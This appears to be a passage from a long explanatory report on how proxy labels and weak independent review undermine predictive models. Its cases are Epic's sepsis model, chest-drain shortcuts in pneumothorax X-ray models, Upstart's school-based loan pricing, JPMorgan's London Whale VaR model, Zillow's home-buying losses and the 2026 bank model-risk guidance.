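Kamran and colleagues combined the hospital's existing records, which had a score for every patient and a time for every order, with the clinical knowledge that a doctor who orders a blood culture is often already worried. They did not need access to the model's code or training data.

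### A new label that still depends on doctors

In October 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported on company documents in which Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use and adopted a more commonly accepted definition of sepsis onset. Dutta and colleagues date the release of version 2 to November 2022. This version combines many small decision trees and is trained to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria.

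The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. The team also repeated the test that the first model had failed, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model caught, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

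At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under SEP-1 and 0.85 under the surveillance definition. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, and counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than version 1's at Michigan, but the drop suggests that the model still performs better once a doctor has begun to look for sepsis.

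Sepsis labels depend on doctors' decisions even when they follow a consensus definition. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which researchers usually identify by checking whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrates the problem with data on 620 intensive care patients in Germany. Without suspected infection among its inputs, a simple model had a fit of only 6% to the Sepsis-3 label. Adding that input raised the fit to 98%, and the model then used no other input. Nearly all the patients with a suspected infection in this dataset also had failing organs, so suspected infection was practically the same as the label. Hagmann and colleagues did not test Epic's model, but version 2 of that model does use medication records as inputs.

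The definition also affects which alarms count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their label leaves out patients with sepsis who were never treated for it. If the model flagged such a patient and nobody acted, the test would record a false alarm, even though this is the patient the alarm should help most. The opposite error is also possible, because staff at the four health systems could see the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help get a doubtful case recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, because the sites had already been using version 1 for alerts and their sepsis rates did not change. Mass General Brigham avoided this second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

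### What 11.4% precision means on a ward

The model had an AUROC of 0.89, but because sepsis is rare, even a good ranking produces many false alarms. Dutta and colleagues found that, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases with a precision of 11.4%.

Out of 1,000 typical encounters, about 29 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 212 patients, of whom about 24 would develop sepsis and 188 would not, and it would miss the other 5 cases. Staff would therefore have to assess almost nine flagged patients to find one true case. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

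Most of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, so a hospital ward would have a different mix of patients. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was twice as high. If a ward took in 100 such patients, about 10 would have sepsis. The model would flag 36 patients, including seven of those with sepsis, and miss the other three. Precision is better for this group, at 19.5%, but the model flags more than a third of the patients.

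Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Having a nurse take a quick second look at 36 patients would probably be worth the time if it brought treatment forward for a few of the seven. Giving antibiotics to all 36 would expose 29 people to drugs for a condition they did not have. Staff can also stop reading alerts that come too often. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the first model sent so many that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off.

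These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2, without local training, both per patient and per prediction on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area system. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether recent scores correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly measure is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences, though its result depends on the length of the prediction window.

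Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In a simulation at Tufts, however, muting further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later alert that would have mattered.

### Why hospitals have to test for themselves

The model performed so differently across the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied that a vendor's average is of little use to a particular hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, MetroHealth could set its alarm at a score of 35, with 20% precision, but Michigan had to set it at 14, with 13% precision. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model could give them no reliable warning, a gap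 that an overall AUROC would not reveal.

The first version's performance had varied in the same way. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A large academic hospital is likely to have all three.

*Local validation* means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. Mass General Brigham provides a useful example for other hospitals. Staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it for almost six months at nine hospitals, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. The team included people from emergency medicine, infectious diseases and the health system's digital department. They checked a random sample of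 35 patient records to confirm that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly, compared three definitions of sepsis, and repeated Kamran and colleagues' test using scores from before doctors acted.

All this takes staff and time, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without any internal validation. Their four sites could not run a silent comparison of both versions because clinicians already depended on the alerts. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used the original.

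Silent testing cannot show whether patients do better, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presented a study from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University as support for sepsis warnings, but Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. However, that study used billing codes to identify sepsis, so if the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if treatment had not changed.

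### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Treatment can also leave traces in an image. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air escapes into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so a model that helps find collapsed lungs is most useful for patients without a drain.

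The radiologist Oakden-Rayner viewed around 100 random images from each disease category in public X-ray collections for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), to see what the labels meant in practice. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then examined a model trained on one of these collections, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model reproduced a well-known system for detecting 14 chest conditions, and its AUROC for pneumothorax, 0.87, closely matched the published result.

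The radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, looked at the cases the model had got wrong. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 and a precision of 90% on cases with a drain, but 0.77 and 60% on cases without one. The overall score had mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated.

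This could happen even if every label was correct. A collapsed lung with a drain in place is still a collapsed lung, and the model was right to report it. The test set did not expose the problem because it had the high proportion of drains expected in hospital X-rays of this condition. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, noticing the problem required someone who knew what treatment these patients had received and why it mattered.

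Software can help narrow the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the pneumothorax images into groups, based on the model's internal representation of each one. Drains were present in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few. A developer could have obtained those groups without a radiologist, but would still have had to notice the tubes and realise they were a treatment. The same method failed to separate the important groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The paper also acknowledges that a reviewer looking through errors may overlook a dangerous kind of case that rarely appears.

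Once a specialist had identified the drain, other people could look for it. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no medical imaging experience taught themselves to recognise chest drains and labelled them in a second large collection. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used drain labels to investigate why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. The difference was significant when drains occurred at their natural rates in each sex but not when the researchers balanced those rates, so much of the apparent sex bias came from the drains.

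A model can avoid this flaw. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system on 2,557 chest X-ray studies and found an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, with no meaningful loss in patients with or without drains. The study came from the company behind the product, though Oakden-Rayner was also an author. For the test, three specialist chest radiologists determined which patients had a collapsed lung and which had a drain.

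## A lender that priced loans by borrowers' schools

Upstart is an American company whose software decides who gets a personal loan from its partner banks and at what price. It opened its lending platform in 2014 to serve people who fare badly under ordinary credit scoring, such as young adults and recent immigrants with short credit histories. Upstart says its model used more than 1,500 variables. Most came from credit files, but some described the applicant's education.

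### Predicting default and lending lawfully

The model estimates how likely an applicant is to default (fail to repay) and how likely they are to repay early, which deprives investors of interest. The software uses these estimates to project the loan's payments over time, and from those it calculates an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan. If that rate exceeds the maximum at every bank the applicant qualifies for, the software rejects the application.

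Repayment is much closer to what a lender cares about than medical spending is to illness. The objective was incomplete rather than aimed at the wrong thing, because the law also restricts how lenders may choose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. Both forbid *disparate treatment*, which means basing a decision on race, sex or another protected characteristic, or on a close proxy for one. Regulators long read both as also forbidding *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at an unnecessary disadvantage. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the civil rights law firm that later monitored Upstart, sets out three questions for judging disparate impact:

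1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could another model serve that need with less disadvantage?

If the answer to all three is yes, keeping the original model is unlawful. Accurate prediction helps only with the second question. A training procedure that minimises error will select a very slightly more accurate model over one that approves many more Black applicants, because its objective doesn't account for groups.

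A borrower's school can act as a proxy for race in such a model even if the developers leave race out. About 90% of students at Howard University are Black, compared with 6% at New York University (NYU), according to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020), a non-profit group. Higher prices for Howard graduates would therefore fall mostly on Black borrowers. Upstart grouped schools by their students' average admission-test scores, but Senator Warren's office pointed out that minority students are concentrated in schools with lower averages. Fair-lending lawyers already knew about this problem. In 2007 New York's attorney general had compared judging students by their school's average default rate to redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. In 2014 a federal bank regulator barred the student lender Sallie Mae from using those rates.

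### Twenty-six quotes for one fictional borrower

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a test that needed no access to the model. The Center requested quotes on Upstart's website for a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. Kat Welbeck, the Center's civil rights counsel, told KPBS (2020) that "the only difference was where he went to school."

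Over five years, the Howard graduate would have paid $3,499 more than the NYU graduate. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which the government classes as a Hispanic-serving institution, would have paid $1,724 more.

Upstart disputed the findings. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart said the Center had made 26 requests over two and a half months using one person's credit report, and that both the report and the model had changed in that time. Upstart attributed about half of the price differences to these changes. It also said that the Howard quote was better than roughly half of the 26, and that no two real applicants would match on so many variables. The Center replied that any relevant change in the credit score happened outside the period it had reported on.

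The changes over time are the most serious objection, because the comparison works only if everything but the school stays fixed. Making all the requests on one day would have avoided most of this dispute. But even by Upstart's estimate, the changes explain only about half of the gap. If they affected every quote equally, the Howard graduate would still pay about $1,750 more. Howard's place in the middle of the 26 also matters, because the Center published only three quotes, too few to show how closely prices followed race. Because the applicants were fictional, the test also couldn't show how many real Black borrowers paid more or whether Howard graduates default more often. It gave good reason to think that the school affected the price, but outsiders could not learn much more without Upstart's data.

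They got access through negotiation. In July 2020 the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, sent Upstart a letter alleging that the company was probably breaking both lending laws. In December the three agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) let the monitor choose its tests after consulting the parties.

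### What Upstart changed and what the monitor saw

Before any testing began, Upstart switched from grouping schools by admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, and it added a correction for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a school earn 10% more than the average for these schools, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all schools. Upstart says the correction covers more than 400 schools. But a college needs only 25% Hispanic enrolment to count as Hispanic-serving under federal law, so the correction leaves out some of the schools that worried the Center.

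The monitor tested only the altered model and did not measure the effect of the changes, so its reports cannot show how much the original use of schools had disadvantaged Black applicants.

For its second report (2021), Relman Colfax had Upstart's list of variables, its loan records, applications from early 2021 and a replica of the model. The firm brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record race, so the team used Upstart's estimates of race, which were based on surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

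The team first checked for proxies for race by training simple models to predict a borrower's race from all of Upstart's variables. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.495, while random guessing in proportion to each group's size scored 0.434. No single variable stood out as a predictor. This offers some reassurance about the revised school variable, although the method cannot detect proxies that Upstart's model creates internally by combining variables.

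For disparate impact, the team compared approval rates:

approval ratio = share of Black applicants approved ÷ share of white applicants approved

Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as requiring a search for alternatives. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022, and no other tested group's did. Differences in APR stayed within the monitor's limits.

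Upstart's internal figures for early 2021 showed the same gap once the monitor's threshold was applied. The lawyers knew to compare raw approval rates, without adjusting for credit scores, because even a legitimate factor may have a less harmful replacement. A developer who adjusted first could have attributed the gap to credit scores and never looked for a replacement. Upstart also checks whether its model overpredicts default for one group relative to another, but a model can pass that check even when a less harmful alternative exists, much as Optum's score was nearly unbiased as a forecast of cost.

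### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model that meets the same business need with smaller differences between groups. To find one, the monitor's team repeatedly retrained the model with different combinations of variables removed and different training settings, then measured each version's accuracy and approval ratio. None of the models used race as an input.

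To see how the choice works, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and a developer measures each model's error on the same five test sets.

| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Black applicants approved | 400 | 440 | 460 |
| Approval ratio | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Error on the five test sets | 170, 190, 200, 210, 230 | 175, 194, 206, 215, 235 | 185, 205, 215, 225, 245 |
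| Average error | 200 | 205 | 215 |

The current model's error varies a lot from one test set to the next. Its average has a standard error of 10 points, so a new set of five tests would give an average between 190 and 210 about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax proposed accepting any alternative whose average falls within that range. Model A qualifies and would approve 40 more Black applicants. Model B would approve 60 more, but its error is too high to qualify.

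Upstart compares the models test by test. Model A is worse by 4 to 6 points on all five tests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and Upstart would reject Model A.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) gives a standard error of 10 points for Upstart's model. An alternative called Model 2 raised the approval ratio for Black applicants but performed 4.8 points worse. Model 4 brought every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90 but performed 15.3 points worse. Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The public reports omit the actual approval ratios and error scores to protect Upstart's commercial secrets.

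### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart's comparison is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another, because both face the same easy and hard cases. The monitor asked whether the difference is large enough to matter. It argued that Upstart releases its model knowing that the error could fall anywhere in the range, so it must consider the whole range acceptable. But a lender may accept unpredictable error only because it has no choice, and Model 2's error would be just as unpredictable, with a worse average. The range also depends on the number of test sets. The monitor calculated that the range would shrink to about 5 points with 15 test sets instead of five, and Model 2 would then barely qualify.

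The monitor also trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory version on older loans. The less discriminatory version was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five portions of that later data. If conditions change that much after release, a small advantage in testing may not last. The experiment was imperfect because the team had used some of the later data to decide which variables to drop. Model 2 also predicted default alone practically as well as the existing model, so its extra error seems to have come from forecasting early repayment.

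Other figures favour Upstart. It typically updates its model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, so it has some reason to regard a loss of 4.8 points as real. The monitor estimated that Model 2 would increase the number of accepted loans, and with it Upstart's fees, by 3.7%, but would cut the expected profit of the banks and investors supplying the money by 3.6%. For Model 4, it estimated a 10.5% increase in loans and fees and a 12.2% cut in expected profit. These estimates assume that the existing model's forecasts are true, which favours that model in the comparison.

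Nobody could check that assumption properly because Upstart has repayment records only for people it approved. This is an example of the selective labels that Guerdan and colleagues describe. If the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, the records won't show the mistake. On older loans, the existing model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred.

According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart refused the monitor's accuracy standard but adopted nearly all of its other recommendations, including a test for disparate impact before every update and the 0.90 threshold. The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because developers tune the existing model for accuracy. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart answered that its stricter approach can still bring substantial improvement,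 a claim the monitor did not verify. Relman Colfax also conceded that a court might side with Upstart, and it reached no conclusion on whether the company had broken the law.

### The case for Upstart's approach

Upstart's best argument is that rejected applicants go to lenders who rely on conventional credit scores, which also differ by race, or borrow on worse terms. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, published results from Upstart's own tests. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a more traditional model, and its average APR was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

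If these figures are right, Black borrowers gained from the model even while its approval ratio stayed below 0.90, and removing useful variables to improve the ratio could undo some of that gain. Lenders and investors might also withdraw money from a model that predicts their returns less accurately. Upstart called the disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

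However, Upstart built the traditional model used in the comparison, and the CFPB did not repeat the analysis. Approving more applicants can also leave the gap between groups unchanged or widen it. Suppose the traditional model had an approval ratio of 0.80. If Black approvals rose by 29% and white approvals by 23%, the ratio would rise to 0.84. If the increases were reversed, it would fall to 0.76. More importantly, beating a traditional model does not settle the third legal question. Model 2 would have approved more Black applicants than Upstart's existing model did, so the existing model and a traditional credit score were not the only options.

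### Disparate impact in 2026

The law on that question has since changed. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB reasoned that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that these words do not refer to an action's effects.

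Disparate treatment remains illegal, so a lender cannot use race or a close proxy for it. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. But for personal loans like most of Upstart's, the federal regulation no longer requires a lender that finds a Model 2 to adopt it.

The rule also narrows another option that Upstart had suggested during the monitorship, a *special purpose credit programme*, which deliberately extends credit to a disadvantaged group. Upstart proposed offering lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the idea. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the rule "practically eliminates" such programmes at for-profit lenders.

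Courts may yet reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The plaintiffs' lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the agreement with Upstart.

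## Independent model review in banks and its failure at JPMorgan

Upstart's monitor could find a less discriminatory model and recommend it, but the company was free to refuse. American bank regulators had asked for stronger oversight in 2011, by reviewers inside each bank who could stop it from using a model.

### What regulators asked for in 2011

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the guidance, a model can cause harm if it contains errors or if a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Health systems made the second mistake when they used a forecast of spending to choose patients for extra care.

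Some of the advice bears directly on misspecified objectives. Developers should begin with a clear statement of purpose, and should identify, justify and document any proxies in their data. Each bank should also keep an inventory of all its models that records what each is for, how staff use it, any restrictions, and who built and checked it. A reviewer can then notice when staff are using a model for a purpose it wasn't built for.

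Before using a model, a bank should have it *validated* by people who didn't build it, don't use it, and have no stake in the result. They examine the model's reasoning and data and compare its outputs with what happened. After release, they keep monitoring the model and review it at least once a year. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should resolve them before using the model, or use it only under tight constraints.

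The agencies call the underlying principle *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its covering letter that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with a trading desk's profits has poor incentives. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence means having the authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and reporting to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. The agencies suggested judging influence by results, such as past cases in which a review led the bank to change a model.

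A bank's traders and managers know the business best, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned against relying on them to review the bank's models. People who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and they may assume the model is safe because the decisions based on it look favourable.

### How a limit on risk becomes something to minimise

*Value at risk* (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan's main version used a 95% confidence level over one day, so losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in 20. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero,

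VaR = 1.645 × σ × V

where V is the value of the portfolio, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of its daily percentage change), and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that marks off the worst 5% of days. For a $10 billion portfolio with a volatility of 0.6%, VaR is about $99 million.

The figure doesn't measure how large losses could be on the worst 5% of days. Two portfolios could both have a VaR of $99 million even if one would lose $150 million in a crisis and the other $2 billion.

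Banks set limits on VaR to restrain their traders. The intended outcome is that the bank never loses more than it can afford, and VaR is the proxy. A trader under such a limit has, in effect, this objective:

maximise expected profit, subject to VaR ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is $95 million, so the portfolio above is $4 million over. The trader can sell some of it, which is what the bank wants. Switching to positions that rarely lose money but lose a lot when they do would also lower VaR, but it would put the bank in more danger.

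A third option is to change how the bank estimates σ. If a new model puts volatility at 0.3%, measured VaR drops to $49 million, and the trader can expand the portfolio to about $19 billion before reaching the limit. If the old estimate was right, the larger portfolio's true VaR is $190 million, twice what the bank meant to allow. This can happen without dishonesty, because traders on a desk that is over its limit have a strong reason to look for faults that make VaR too high and little reason to look for faults that make it too low.

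### A new model for an office over its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that this portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The positions were so large that the press nicknamed the trader behind them the London Whale.

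In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. They did so because they expected a new model to lower VaR soon, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation from that July.

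According to the January 2013 report by the bank's management task force, the mathematician in the London office who built the model had never built a VaR model before and reported to the trader who had asked for it. The modeller, the trader and the office's risk staff all believed the old model overstated the risk.

The office began using the new model's figures on 27 January. According to the Senate subcommittee, the change in model cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million, well inside the limit. In May the bank abandoned the new model and recalculated the office's average VaR for the first quarter with the old one, which raised the figure from $67 million to $129 million.

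The task force later found that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide it by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended calculation would give 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

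That was an ordinary coding error, and on its own it would have little to do with objectives. But it produced the result everybody expected. If it had doubled the office's VaR instead, the traders would have been even further over their limit, and someone would probably have looked for the error.

### What the reviewers noticed

JPMorgan had the kind of unit that the 2011 guidance recommended. The bank said in its July presentation that an "independent Model Review Group" had approved the model.

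The reviewers did notice a problem, which was that staff were calculating VaR by hand in a series of spreadsheets. The task force's report calls this process "error prone", as quoted by CFO, a publication for finance executives. The regulators had warned about such spreadsheets nine months earlier. The Model Review Group still approved the model on 30 January, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis to believe that the office could do this in the time allowed, and neither they nor the office's risk managers checked afterwards whether it had.

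The task force also found that the reviewers had required only limited *back-testing* (comparing a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses) and had not analysed the results well enough. This mattered because the traders may have been right that the old model overstated risk, which would have been a good reason to correct it.

Back-testing is a good way to settle such a disagreement. Over 100 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR about five times. If a model reports half the true figure and returns follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it about 21 times. A few months of data would usually reveal an error that large, provided the reviewers had reliable daily results for positions like those the office now held. The 2011 guidance also recommends testing the old and new versions of a model side by side against actual outcomes.

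The task force attributed the approval partly to pressure. The office was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The office's own risk managers were no substitute for independent reviewers, because they were not independent enough to challenge the traders, as CFO also reported.

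The task force was not independent either, since it consisted of the bank's own managers. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed to a passage where the task force called its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". This is a reason to be cautious about how the report divides the blame among executives, although it did find that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Its account of the model is easier to trust because it embarrasses the bank and because the Senate subcommittee reached similar conclusions from the bank's emails and records.

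### Warnings from other measures

VaR was one of several measures the office used, and the others looked much worse. One estimated how much the portfolio would gain or lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office exceeded its limit on this measure by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Another, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated an extreme loss over a year. Around the start of March it indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. The office's senior risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". Across all its measures, the office breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

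At the end of January, on the same day the reviewers approved the model, the trader known as the London Whale wrote to a supervisor that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". The trader was an expert in this market, and a reviewer who had asked about the positions might have learned that the bank could not sell them without moving prices against itself. A one-day VaR does not account for this because it assumes the bank could exit its positions quickly.

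The new model was only partly to blame for the $6.2 billion loss. Even the old model's figure of $129 million was tiny by comparison, because VaR describes a single day and the losses built up over months. Senior managers had already raised one limit and could have raised it again. But under the old model, the traders would have had to keep asking for increases. The new model removed the need for those requests, each of which would have given someone outside the office an occasion to look at what the traders were buying.

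### Zillow and its pricing specialists

By contrast, domain experts at Zillow, an American property website, were involved in individual decisions. In 2018 the company began buying homes directly from owners to resell within months. An algorithm estimated what each home would sell for, and pricing specialists could review the result before Zillow made an offer.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. The company said it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032.

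Parker and Putzier of the Wall Street Journal reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) that, according to unnamed current and former employees, Zillow tried to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival, by making higher offers and buying more homes. The employees said Zillow also limited its pricing specialists' ability to question the algorithm's prices.

Both accounts could be true. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, after the housing market turned, which supports Barton's view that forecasting was difficult for anyone. But a company that finds prices hard to forecast has reason to buy fewer homes or offer less for them, and if the employees were right, Zillow did the opposite.

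Volume is also a risky target for this kind of business, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose ten homes are each worth $300,000, and an algorithm values five at $290,000 and five at $310,000. Its average error is zero. If owners know what their homes are worth and the company offers the algorithm's figure, only the five overvalued homes will sell, and the company will overpay by $10,000 on each. The average error doesn't reflect this loss because it includes the five homes the company doesn't buy. A local specialist who knows, for example, that a house backs on to a busy road can correct some of these errors before the company buys.

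The public evidence does not show whether Zillow's specialists would have prevented the losses. At the hospital that used Optum's score, doctors' discretion made little difference to who got extra care. The bank guidance, which did not apply to Zillow, sensibly advises banks to test such judgments by recording every *override*, when someone rejects or alters a model's output, along with the reason, and comparing the results. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that if overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model, the model probably needs revision. Under this approach, Zillow would have compared the algorithm's price, the specialist's price and the eventual sale price for each home. A company that restricts overrides to buy faster loses the specialists' corrections and the evidence of whether those corrections help.

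### The 2026 revision and AI

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

Much of the rest of the new guidance is looser than the old. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new guidance also drops the warning about users who leave favourable results unchallenged.

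JPMorgan's experience bears on two of the changes. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on the bank's organisational structure. JPMorgan's experience supports this, since its separate review group approved the model anyway. But the agencies also accept a bank using a model before validation is complete, for instance because of "an urgent business need", as long as it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The traders in London could have argued in January 2012 that they had such a need.

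The revised guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to a large bank's machine-learning model for predicting loan defaults. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises this gap. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

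### What an independent review needs

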